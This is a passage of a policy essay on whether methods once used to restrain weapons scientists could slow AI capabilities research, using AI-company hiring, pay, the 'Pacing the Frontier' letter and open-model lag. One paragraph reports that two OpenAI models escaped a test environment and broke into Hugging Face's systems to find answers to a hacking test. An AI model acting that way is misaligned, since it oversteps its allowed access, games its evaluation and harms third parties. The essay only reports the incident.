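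A lower ratio is not enough by itself, because the 500 extra capabilities researchers might bring dangerous systems closer. One way to allow for this is to assume that the same percentage growth in either field matters equally. A programme that adds *s* safety researchers and *c* capabilities researchers then breaks even when

s / 1,000 = c / 10,000, or c = 10s

On this assumption, a programme does good as long as it sends fewer than ten people into capabilities work for each one it sends into safety work. Someone from MATS argued in the same discussion that the limit was probably closer to a hundred, though ten was not a crazy estimate.

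The real numbers are far from either limit. The same person said that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. Another commenter quoted an earlier count of about 33 to one, which excluded independent researchers. The counts may have used different definitions, but alumni may also move into capabilities work over time, so it would be worth tracking them for longer than a year or two.

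The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, but the most damaging objection concerns a few people who had unusually large effects. One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, founded as a result of efforts to interest people in catastrophic risks. If so, those efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. Others replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with making so many people take the risks seriously, and that the companies may not have sped AI up by much. Counting alumni can't settle this, because a programme with an excellent ratio could still do great harm through one graduate who founds a successful company.

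Some work is also hard to classify as either safety research or capabilities research. Anthropic's fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in blockchain contracts, the programs that move money on some digital currency networks. The result was a warning that AI could carry out profitable attacks by itself, but the fellows had to build a capable attacker to produce it. Anthropic's programme also has separate tracks for reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results, and for the performance of machine-learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Both are useful for safety but also central to making models more powerful.

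This resembles the dispute over American grants that helped Russian weapons institutes recruit young scientists. A fellow who joins Anthropic's safety staff has done what the fellowship's supporters wanted. But the company also builds some of the most powerful AI systems, and good safety research may help it sell them. Whether people count that fellow as a success depends on whether they think a cautious company at the frontier makes everyone safer or that no company should build such systems.

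### Persuading people already in the field

Arkose, a small nonprofit, wrote to between 200 and 500 experienced machine-learning researchers a week, offering a call about the risks of AI and ways to work on them. Only 2.3 percent responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it spoke to 311 people, for 37 minutes on average, and nearly all had just one call.

Arkose reported that 78 percent of the people who gave feedback said their call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 percent of those it called gave feedback, so the positive answers came from about 126 people, or 41 percent of those called. Arkose asked participants again after six months but, for privacy reasons, did not publish individual career changes. It closed in 2025 because no funder would support it. Funders gave it very little feedback, but it guessed that they might have feared that clumsy outreach would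 put senior researchers off AI safety.

A 37-minute call takes little effort compared with the evenings that biologists spent arguing about mirror life. But those biologists could pursue most of their other research after giving up work on mirror cells, while a capabilities researcher who accepts the argument for safety may have to change jobs.

The earlier example also helps explain why funders prefer newcomers. If one of the 10,000 capabilities researchers moves to safety, capabilities research shrinks by 0.01 percent while safety research grows by 0.1 percent. Nearly all the benefit comes from the extra safety researcher, and a talented student could provide most of that benefit for less money. Converting an established researcher is worth much more if that person leads a field or can influence colleagues.

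Some people have therefore suggested paying the leaders. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a 2022 online post, discusses giving prominent AI researchers large sums to spend time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Proponents hoped that researchers who tried and failed to solve the problem would come to take it seriously.

One reader jokingly suggested reversing the plan by giving a hundred alignment researchers $1 million each to spend three months explaining why AI will be misaligned, with a further $100 million for an argument that capabilities researchers could not refute. He said they would probably fail and then admit that there was no problem. Another reader replied that he himself would fail and not change his mind at all, and that he expected capabilities researchers to react the same way to the original offer. The objection is fair,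 because failing to solve a problem is weak evidence that it matters, particularly for someone who was paid to try.

The post itself warned that the plan could backfire by making more people want to build human-level AI first. Telling an ambitious engineer that AI may soon transform the world can encourage them to work on it, whereas a physicist whom Western officials asked not to help Iraq already knew what a bomb could do.

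*Recruit the World’s best for AGI Alignment* proposes hiring from outside the field instead, by offering the world's best mathematicians and programmers about $5 million each to work on safety for a year. It suggests that some contracts could reach $1 billion. Hiring outsiders would avoid teaching AI companies' staff to race, but it would do nothing to slow capabilities research, and a brilliant mathematician might need much of the year to learn what the open problems were.

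Others have asked whether donors could pay capabilities researchers to sign contracts promising not to do such work for a fixed time. However, the companies could use the salaries they saved to hire other people. A generous offer might also attract people to capabilities research in the hope of being paid to stop.

### Paid not to work for a rival

Google DeepMind has in effect paid some researchers to do nothing, though for commercial reasons. In April 2025, Business Insider reported, based on accounts from former employees, that non-compete clauses barred people who left DeepMind's British operation from joining a competitor for a fixed period, while DeepMind went on paying them. Two of the former employees said that six months was common, including for people who had worked on Gemini models, and that some senior researchers had year-long agreements, according to Heise's *Google pays AI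 employees to do nothing for a year*.

Google did not deny this. According to Windows Central, it said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". British courts enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, but California, where many of DeepMind's competitors are based, bans them.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, made the complaint public in March 2025. He was by then a vice president at Microsoft AI, a competitor that wanted to hire DeepMind staff. According to TechSpot, he wrote that someone at DeepMind contacted him every week "in despair" to ask how to escape, and he urged staff not to sign such agreements.

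The non-competes show that a company can keep highly paid researchers away from their work for up to a year, if it has a contract and is willing to pay. Some of the researchers hated being away even on full pay, which suggests that a donor seeking volunteers for a long absence would have to offer more than a salary. AI research moves so fast that a year away damages a researcher's reputation and leaves their knowledge out of date.

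The effect on the whole field is probably small. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them leave each year and every one of them sits out six months. The field loses 50 person-years of work, or 5 percent of what the laboratory's staff could do in a year, and less if their replacements are good.

Non-competes also keep researchers from joining competitors only temporarily. In the year to August 2026, 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind went to three competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to data from the firm Zeki in Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). At most, non-competes delayed some of these moves.

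DeepMind has restricted publication for similar reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. Unlike the physicists who agreed among themselves in 1940 to withhold their fission results because of the danger, DeepMind's researchers were following company rules meant to stop competitors from benefiting. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions for scientists and so encouraged some to leave with the knowledge the embargo was meant to protect.

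### Protests, resignations and pledges

In 2018 Google's staff made the company give up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen later resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons, though it said it would continue other work for the military.

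Google's employees had more power than the physicists who refused money for missile defence, because Google already depended on its engineers and the Maven contract was a tiny part of its business. The physicists were turning down grants that thousands of others wanted. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Two of its executives cited global competition over AI as one reason.

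Objections to weapons may be easier to organise than objections to capabilities research in general. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Most opposed work in their field on weapons that choose and kill their own targets, but far fewer objected to military logistics software. Researchers who object to a weapon know which work to refuse, whereas those worried about AI becoming too powerful may find that almost any improvement to a model contributes to what they fear.

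Several people have resigned from AI companies with public warnings. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. In January 2025 Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced that he had left OpenAI and was frightened by the pace of development. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril, and not only from AI.

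Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who stopped helping to build the bomb, Leike, Adler and Sharma had mostly worked on making AI safer. When safety researchers leave, the company loses some of its safety research and keeps its capabilities staff. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, but Anthropic also develops frontier models.

Researchers who leave an AI company can at least tell their colleagues why. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the agreement after journalists reported it. Such an agreement could have stopped a researcher from warning colleagues, much as the intelligence chief at Los Alamos kept Rotblat's colleagues from learning why he left.

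*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests that researchers at the leading companies pledge to pause AI development only if certain conditions are met. If the condition is that enough other people have signed, nobody has to give up a job without achieving anything. The pledge against missile defence money did not protect its first signers in this way.

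People who expect the condition never to be met can sign a conditional pledge without expecting to act on it, so the list may include many who would back out if it were met. The proposal would ideally cover Meta and xAI as well, and its author agreed with a reader that models from the next group of companies were not far behind the leaders. If so, the signatories would need either researchers at many more companies to join them or a government willing to stop the companies that carried on. The author was still asking researchers what they might accept.

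### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a larger group, employees of the leading AI companies, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few sentences. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and soon passed 1,200. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reported that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines.

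The statement says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, AI may improve faster than anyone can understand or control it, and society may need a way to gain time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

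The open letter's signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. Some news coverage missed this, including the headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi called it the most important open letter in years, and thought so many had signed because people could support preparing the tools for a slowdown even if they doubted that it was time to use them, and without agreeing on how bad the danger was.

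They did not agree. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected several of these comments and noted that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the statement.

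The AI researchers' statement was very different from the letter that Paul Berg and his colleagues published in 1974. Berg's group described two kinds of experiment, stopped doing them and asked everyone else to stop too. The AI researchers named no work that they would give up, so anyone who signed could keep training larger models. The statement therefore got many more signatures, from people who would probably have refused to sign anything stricter.

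The signatories were also unusually senior. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and several of Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter was only partly an appeal from staff to their employers, because some signatories could have slowed their own companies' work and were saying that they would not do so alone.

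Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow" AI development. OpenAI agreed that pacing might be necessary and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company promised in those statements to change its plans, though Thezvi counted both as endorsing the letter. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately reply.

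The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of an incident the week before. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software weaknesses, and apparently concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers. On the day the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He linked this to the new questions raised by the break-in.

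A letter with more than 1,100 signatures takes time to organise, so the organisers had probably started before the disclosure. The incident may still have persuaded some people to sign, and it gave Altman a concrete reason to support an idea his senior researchers were publicly backing. Szilard's appeal for secrecy had likewise won more support once events made the danger obvious.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought the letter was useful mainly for letting everyone know that others also saw a possible need for coordination. Until then, a researcher who favoured slowing down might have assumed that colleagues at other companies did not. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government became involved. Many of the signatories could have started that work immediately, without waiting for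 Washington to act on the letter's request.

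## How far the methods carry over to AI

According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 people have signed the pacing statement. They are in a very different position from the Soviet weapons scientists of 1992, who had lost much of their income. A civilian grant let those scientists go on doing physics or biology. Leading AI researchers are extremely well paid, and several companies compete to hire them. Many also believe that their work will do great good, or at least that it is safer in their hands than in someone else's.

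The request is also different. The ISTC only wanted weapons scientists to stay away from certain employers, but anyone who wants less capabilities research has to ask people to give up work they like at an employer they chose.

### What a buyout would cost

The ISTC's latest totals put its spending at about $1.5 billion on 85,000 scientists over three decades, or roughly $17,600 each. This average is crude because the money also covers equipment, overheads and later training work. The totals published in 2013, before much of the training, come to about $11,600 each.

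OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*. At the ISTC's average spending per scientist, $1.5 million would have covered 85 scientists. The total for all OpenAI employees was about $6 billion, four times what the ISTC has spent in its history.

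Salaries come on top of that. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* reports base pay of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists, based on filings that American employers must make when they hire foreigners. In 2025, the 110 employees of OpenAI's British company received £87 million in pay and £168 million in stock, according to company accounts reported in IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). That is an average of £2.3 million each (about $3.1 million), twice the previous year's figure. The average includes sales and government affairs staff, and researchers earned the most.

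Suppose a donor wanted to pay 1,000 such people to stay out of capabilities research for a year, and only matched what they already earned. The cost would be roughly:

- $2 billion, if each received OpenAI's average stock award and a salary in the middle of the research scientists' range
- $3.1 billion, at the London average
- $7.9 billion, if 50 of them were stars who cost $100 million each and the other 950 cost the London average

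*AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) recounts reports from July 2025 that Meta was offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making large offers. A Meta spokesman disputed the figure, saying that it combined several kinds of pay and that no one had received such a signing bonus.

Matching people's pay might not be enough. For a full month's work, an ISTC grant paid more than four times the $100 that a mid-level Russian researcher usually earned. The grant also funded research, whereas a buyout would pay people to stop doing it, and some former DeepMind staff hated stopping even on full salary. Offering the same multiple of salary as the ISTC did would raise the lowest of these estimates to about $8 billion a year.

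Private donors do not currently give enough to pay for such buyouts. The roughly $150 million that Coefficient Giving's capacity building team gave away in 2025 would buy out about 75 people for a year at the lowest rate. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026. They could afford either of the two cheaper buyouts for less than half a percent of that, but some of them are among the companies hiring the researchers.

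Even a successful buyout might make little difference to the companies. Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, according to figures that 宁 cites, and it kept developing models. A buyout of 1,000 people from five companies would take far fewer from each than Meta lost that year through ordinary turnover. Replacing them would be somewhat harder than this comparison suggests, though, because Meta presumably filled many of its vacancies from the same pool of experienced people that a buyout would shrink.

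### Whom to pay and what to stop

No outsider had a reliable list of Soviet weapons scientists, but recruiters have already made lists of AI researchers. A headhunter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks only about 200 people in China could lead the initial training of a large model. A recruiter at the Chinese company ByteDance says its 2024 list of core researchers had a few hundred names. These are guesses by people whose business depends on researchers being scarce, but they suggest that the world's most important AI researchers may number in the hundreds or low thousands.

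Any such list would soon be out of date. 宁 argues that companies pay extraordinary sums to whoever can clear the current bottleneck, and would pay the same person less once the bottleneck moves. Which knowledge is dangerous probably changes in the same way. A warhead designer's skills could stay dangerous for decades, whereas an AI researcher who has been away for a year or two knows much less that would be useful to a competitor. A short buyout would therefore do more to make an AI researcher's knowledge harmless than a warhead designer's, but the programme would have to keep adding new people.

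It would also have to specify what they must not do. Paul Berg's group needed only two sentences to describe the work it wanted to stop. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology also has clear boundaries. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so an agreement can forbid those two steps and allow the rest. They see no such boundary in AI, because a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

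They are right about finished models, but research may be easier to divide. A rule could forbid training any model with more than a stated amount of computing power. That rule would be as clear as Berg's letter, but it would also stop some harmless large models and allow some dangerous small ones. A rule could instead forbid research led by AI systems, which is closer to what worried the people who signed the pacing statement, but somebody would have to judge how much of each project the AI had led.

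### Skill, weights and chips

Much of the knowledge of how to train a leading model is tacit. Researchers in China call it a recipe, which includes the model's size, the data mixture, the order of training and many small tricks. People learn it from failed experiments that can cost tens of millions of yuan. 智能涌现 describes how Zhou Chang, who had worked on training at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it catch up in models that handle images and video. Some recipes leak before anyone changes jobs, when candidates describe their team's methods in interviews.

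AI researchers resemble bomb designers in these respects, and keeping a few of them away from an employer could slow that employer's work. But a trained model stores the results of their skill in its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can use the model without knowing how to train one. Soviet designers could not put their experience into a file for others to use. Persuading researchers to stop can therefore affect future models but not weights that are already public.

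Computing power is more like plutonium than know-how, because researchers who resign can take what they know with them but not a data centre. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for building AI models. Governments that wanted to slow AI research could therefore restrict chips without having to persuade researchers. Influencing researchers matters more when a group already has the chips or a method needs few of them.

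### Whether employers would agree

Russia let foreigners pay its weapons scientists because it could not pay them properly itself. AI companies can pay their researchers properly, though their leaders have begun to favour restraint in principle. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both urged slower development, while President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

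That is still far from letting staff leave. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June Anthropic had called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development. But according to The State of AI's summary, it would not commit to stopping alone, because that would do little except change which company led. By the same reasoning, a company would object to a buyout that took only its own researchers, but might accept one that took the same share from every company.

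Anthropic has let outsiders in on conditions similar to those at Arzamas-16. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Anyone checking whether a company's researchers had stopped a certain kind of work would need to see much the same evidence.

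### When AI does the research

Soviet institutes could not build weapons without people, but AI companies increasingly use AI to develop AI, which changes how much any one researcher matters. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

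These numbers have serious limits. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The 26 percent figure also describes how Anthropic does its research, not how much faster the research goes. METR found that much of the redacted evidence on that question had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pace.

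Automation raises two of the quantities in the earlier formula for how much a refusal sets back a project, (p − r) × t. A researcher who directs AI agents gets more done, so p goes up, but r goes up too because the replacement also has agents.

Suppose an engineer and her agents do the work of four people, and replacing her takes two months. If her colleagues can take over the agents and do 3.8 people's worth of that work, the project loses (4 − 3.8) × 2 = 0.4 months of one person's work, less than half the loss in the earlier example, where the engineer worked without agents. But if her colleagues already spend all day checking their own agents and can do only one person's worth of her work, the project loses (4 − 1) × 2 = 6 months of one person's work.

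The second case may be closer to the present. The Next Web reported in June that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck. While that lasts, an experienced reviewer who leaves could do more damage than an ordinary programmer would have done a few years ago. If AI learns to do the reviewing too, r will approach p, and a refusal will do the company almost no harm.

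There would also be fewer people to persuade. If a laboratory needed 100 supervisors instead of 1,000 researchers, matching their pay would cost about $310 million a year at the London average, though the supervisors would surely earn more than that average. The best time to persuade them would be after most other researchers had become unnecessary but before the supervisors had. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether anyone would recognise it at the time.

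Automation also makes it more useful to withhold results. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the code and data behind it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and fifteen months later reached roughly the highest score the test can measure. Publication used to help mainly people skilled enough to repeat the work. A competitor without that skill can now get much of it from a model, at least when the code and data are public.

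### How much delay restraint could buy

If the leading laboratories stopped, others would catch up. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives some idea of how soon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that this lag had averaged four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months.

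Suppose all the developers of closed models halted while the developers of open ones continued at the same pace. The open models would reach the leaders' old level after about four months and would then advance the frontier themselves. From then on, each new capability would arrive four months later than it would have without the halt. In general,

delay = the length of the halt or the length of the lag, whichever is shorter

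A one-month halt would delay AI by one month, and a two-year halt by only four.

*How far behind are open models* argues from private tests that public tests underestimate open models' lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. It also warns that some outside companies may run the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap in private tests. The lag also varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Developers of open models might also slow down once they no longer had new closed models to learn from.

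But some closed laboratories might refuse to join the halt, and they could be less than four months behind. The calculation also assumes that researchers at the halted companies would not go and help the laboratories still working.

Four to eight months could be useful. Berg and his colleagues needed only seven months to agree on how to resume their experiments, but their question was narrow. There is no similar agreement about what would make a very capable AI system safe. If only the leaders halted, they would probably make the best use of the time by negotiating with everyone else.

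### Disputes about the nuclear analogy

Proposals to steer AI development often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from it. One encouraging lesson comes from Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, such as giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. A shock from AI might lead governments to consider similar ideas.

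Boudreaux concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. He expects the same response to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Ord pointed out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and argued that AI companies should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep their competitors far behind. His argument is stronger because open models lag only a short time behind the leading ones.

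Klyman and Piliero think the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons misleads more than it helps. Private firms build most AI, whereas states built the weapons. They count 51 notable models produced by firms worldwide in 2023 and two produced by governments. They want governments to spend less effort containing the technology and more agreeing on how to use it. They would also require companies to assess dangerous systems before release, as laboratories assess risky research on pathogens.

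Some have suggested the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible model for AI. They acknowledge that it has no inspection agency, but this is a bigger weakness than they allow. The Soviet Union ran Biopreparat, its biological weapons program, while it was a party to the convention. Rules about risky biological research have worked better when one funder could enforce them, and no funder has as much influence over AI companies as NIH had over molecular biologists in the 1970s.

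Hatz replies to such criticism that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies aren't similar. Nuclear history also supplies concepts and examples of failure, and it makes radical ideas acceptable to discuss. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI because AI is different, that is worth knowing too. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the analogy very hard to refute, since both its successes and its failures are treated as evidence that it is useful.

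Most of this debate is about treaties, agencies and regulation. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups, none of which is about paying or persuading scientists. Whether those methods carry over to AI depends less on how closely AI resembles a bomb than on how closely an AI researcher's choices resemble a weapons scientist's.

### Which methods have the conditions they need

Grants like the ISTC's depended on scientists being poor and their employers consenting, and neither is currently true in AI. Such grants could still help people who already want to leave. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Someone like him needs an income and worthwhile work rather than persuasion, and would probably accept much less money than a researcher who is happy at work.

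Efforts to move weapons scientists permanently into civilian work failed in Russia largely because the closed cities had so few civilian jobs. AI researchers can move much more easily, because their skills are in demand in many industries and safety research is a growing field. But they lack a reason to leave their current work. The managers of a programme to redirect them would also be tempted, as earlier managers were, to measure success by how many people they paid instead of how many changed careers.

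AI researchers do leave their jobs for competitors' offers, but usually to join another frontier company. Threats and violence of the kind used in Egypt and Iran would be criminal as well as wrong, because AI researchers are civilians doing lawful work. Such tactics would also give companies a good reason to hide what their researchers do, which would make every other method harder to use.

AI meets one of the conditions for publication restraint, because a few companies control many of the most valuable results and already withhold some of them, though for commercial reasons. But AI has no equivalent of Gregory Breit, someone whom researchers at all the companies trust and who has the standing to ask them to withhold a result because it is dangerous. Universities and developers of open models also have reasons to publish.

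An AI moratorium would have some of the conditions that Berg's had. Only a few organisations can afford the largest training runs, so few would have to agree. But they mostly provide or raise their own money, so no outside funder can enforce the rule, and researchers still disagree about what to stop and what would have to happen before work resumed.

Refusal may be the most promising method. The high pay that makes a buyout so expensive also suggests that some researchers are hard to replace, and they could refuse without being paid to. Still, pay overstates what a company would lose if someone quit. 宁 argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, and a researcher who retires does not help a rival.

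### Researchers out of work after a halt

A long halt in AI development, or a collapse in its funding, would create the situation most like 1992. The short pauses that companies have announced so far give their staff little reason to look for other jobs. But if a government or an international agreement stopped frontier training for a year or more, companies would have less reason to keep paying their researchers, many of whom would still know how to build the most powerful systems.

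Money could also run out without any agreement. 宁 expects pay to fall faster if the big cloud companies cut investment and run short of cash while credit becomes expensive. Much of a researcher's wealth may be stock in a company that has not yet gone public, and for some employees that stock could be worth little if the company failed or a larger one hired away its leaders.

Researchers would then be cheaper to help. Paying 1,000 of them $465,000 a year, the middle of OpenAI's salary range for research scientists, would cost $465 million, less than a quarter of the cheapest buyout in good times. Most would also have savings, so they would need help less urgently than the Soviet scientists did. They would probably care more about interesting work and access to computers. Raj reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to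 safety work. A halt on the other research would leave much of the rest idle, and these researchers could use some of it.

Their former employers would be more likely to agree to this than they are now, because they could no longer use these people for the work they were hired to do. They would even have a reason to support it. If the halt did not cover every country and company, those outside it would want the researchers' recipes, just as North Korea wanted the missile engineers from Miass. Each researcher they hired would help them catch up to where the leaders had stopped, and would shorten the delay the halt was meant to create.

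Donors or governments would need to have the money, the contracts and a list of projects ready before the halt, and to have decided what kind of AI research the recipients must not do. With a lag of four months, even the eight months that the Americans needed in Iraq would be too long, and the ISTC took much longer.
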